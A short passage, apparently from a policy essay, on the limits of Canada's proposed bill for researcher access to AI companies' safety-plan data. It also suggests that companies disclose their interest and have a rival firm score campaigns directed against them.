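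Canada's bill would let the regulator order a company to give approved researchers some of the data behind its safety plan. But the data would not include users' conversations with the chatbot, and researchers could not learn the circumstances in which the company had notified the police. They therefore could not re-examine a decision like the one OpenAI made in June 2025.

In the meantime, a company can take the simpler step of stating its interest at the top of the report and asking another company to rate any campaign directed against it. Google or Anthropic could have scored the two June campaigns from public posts alone.
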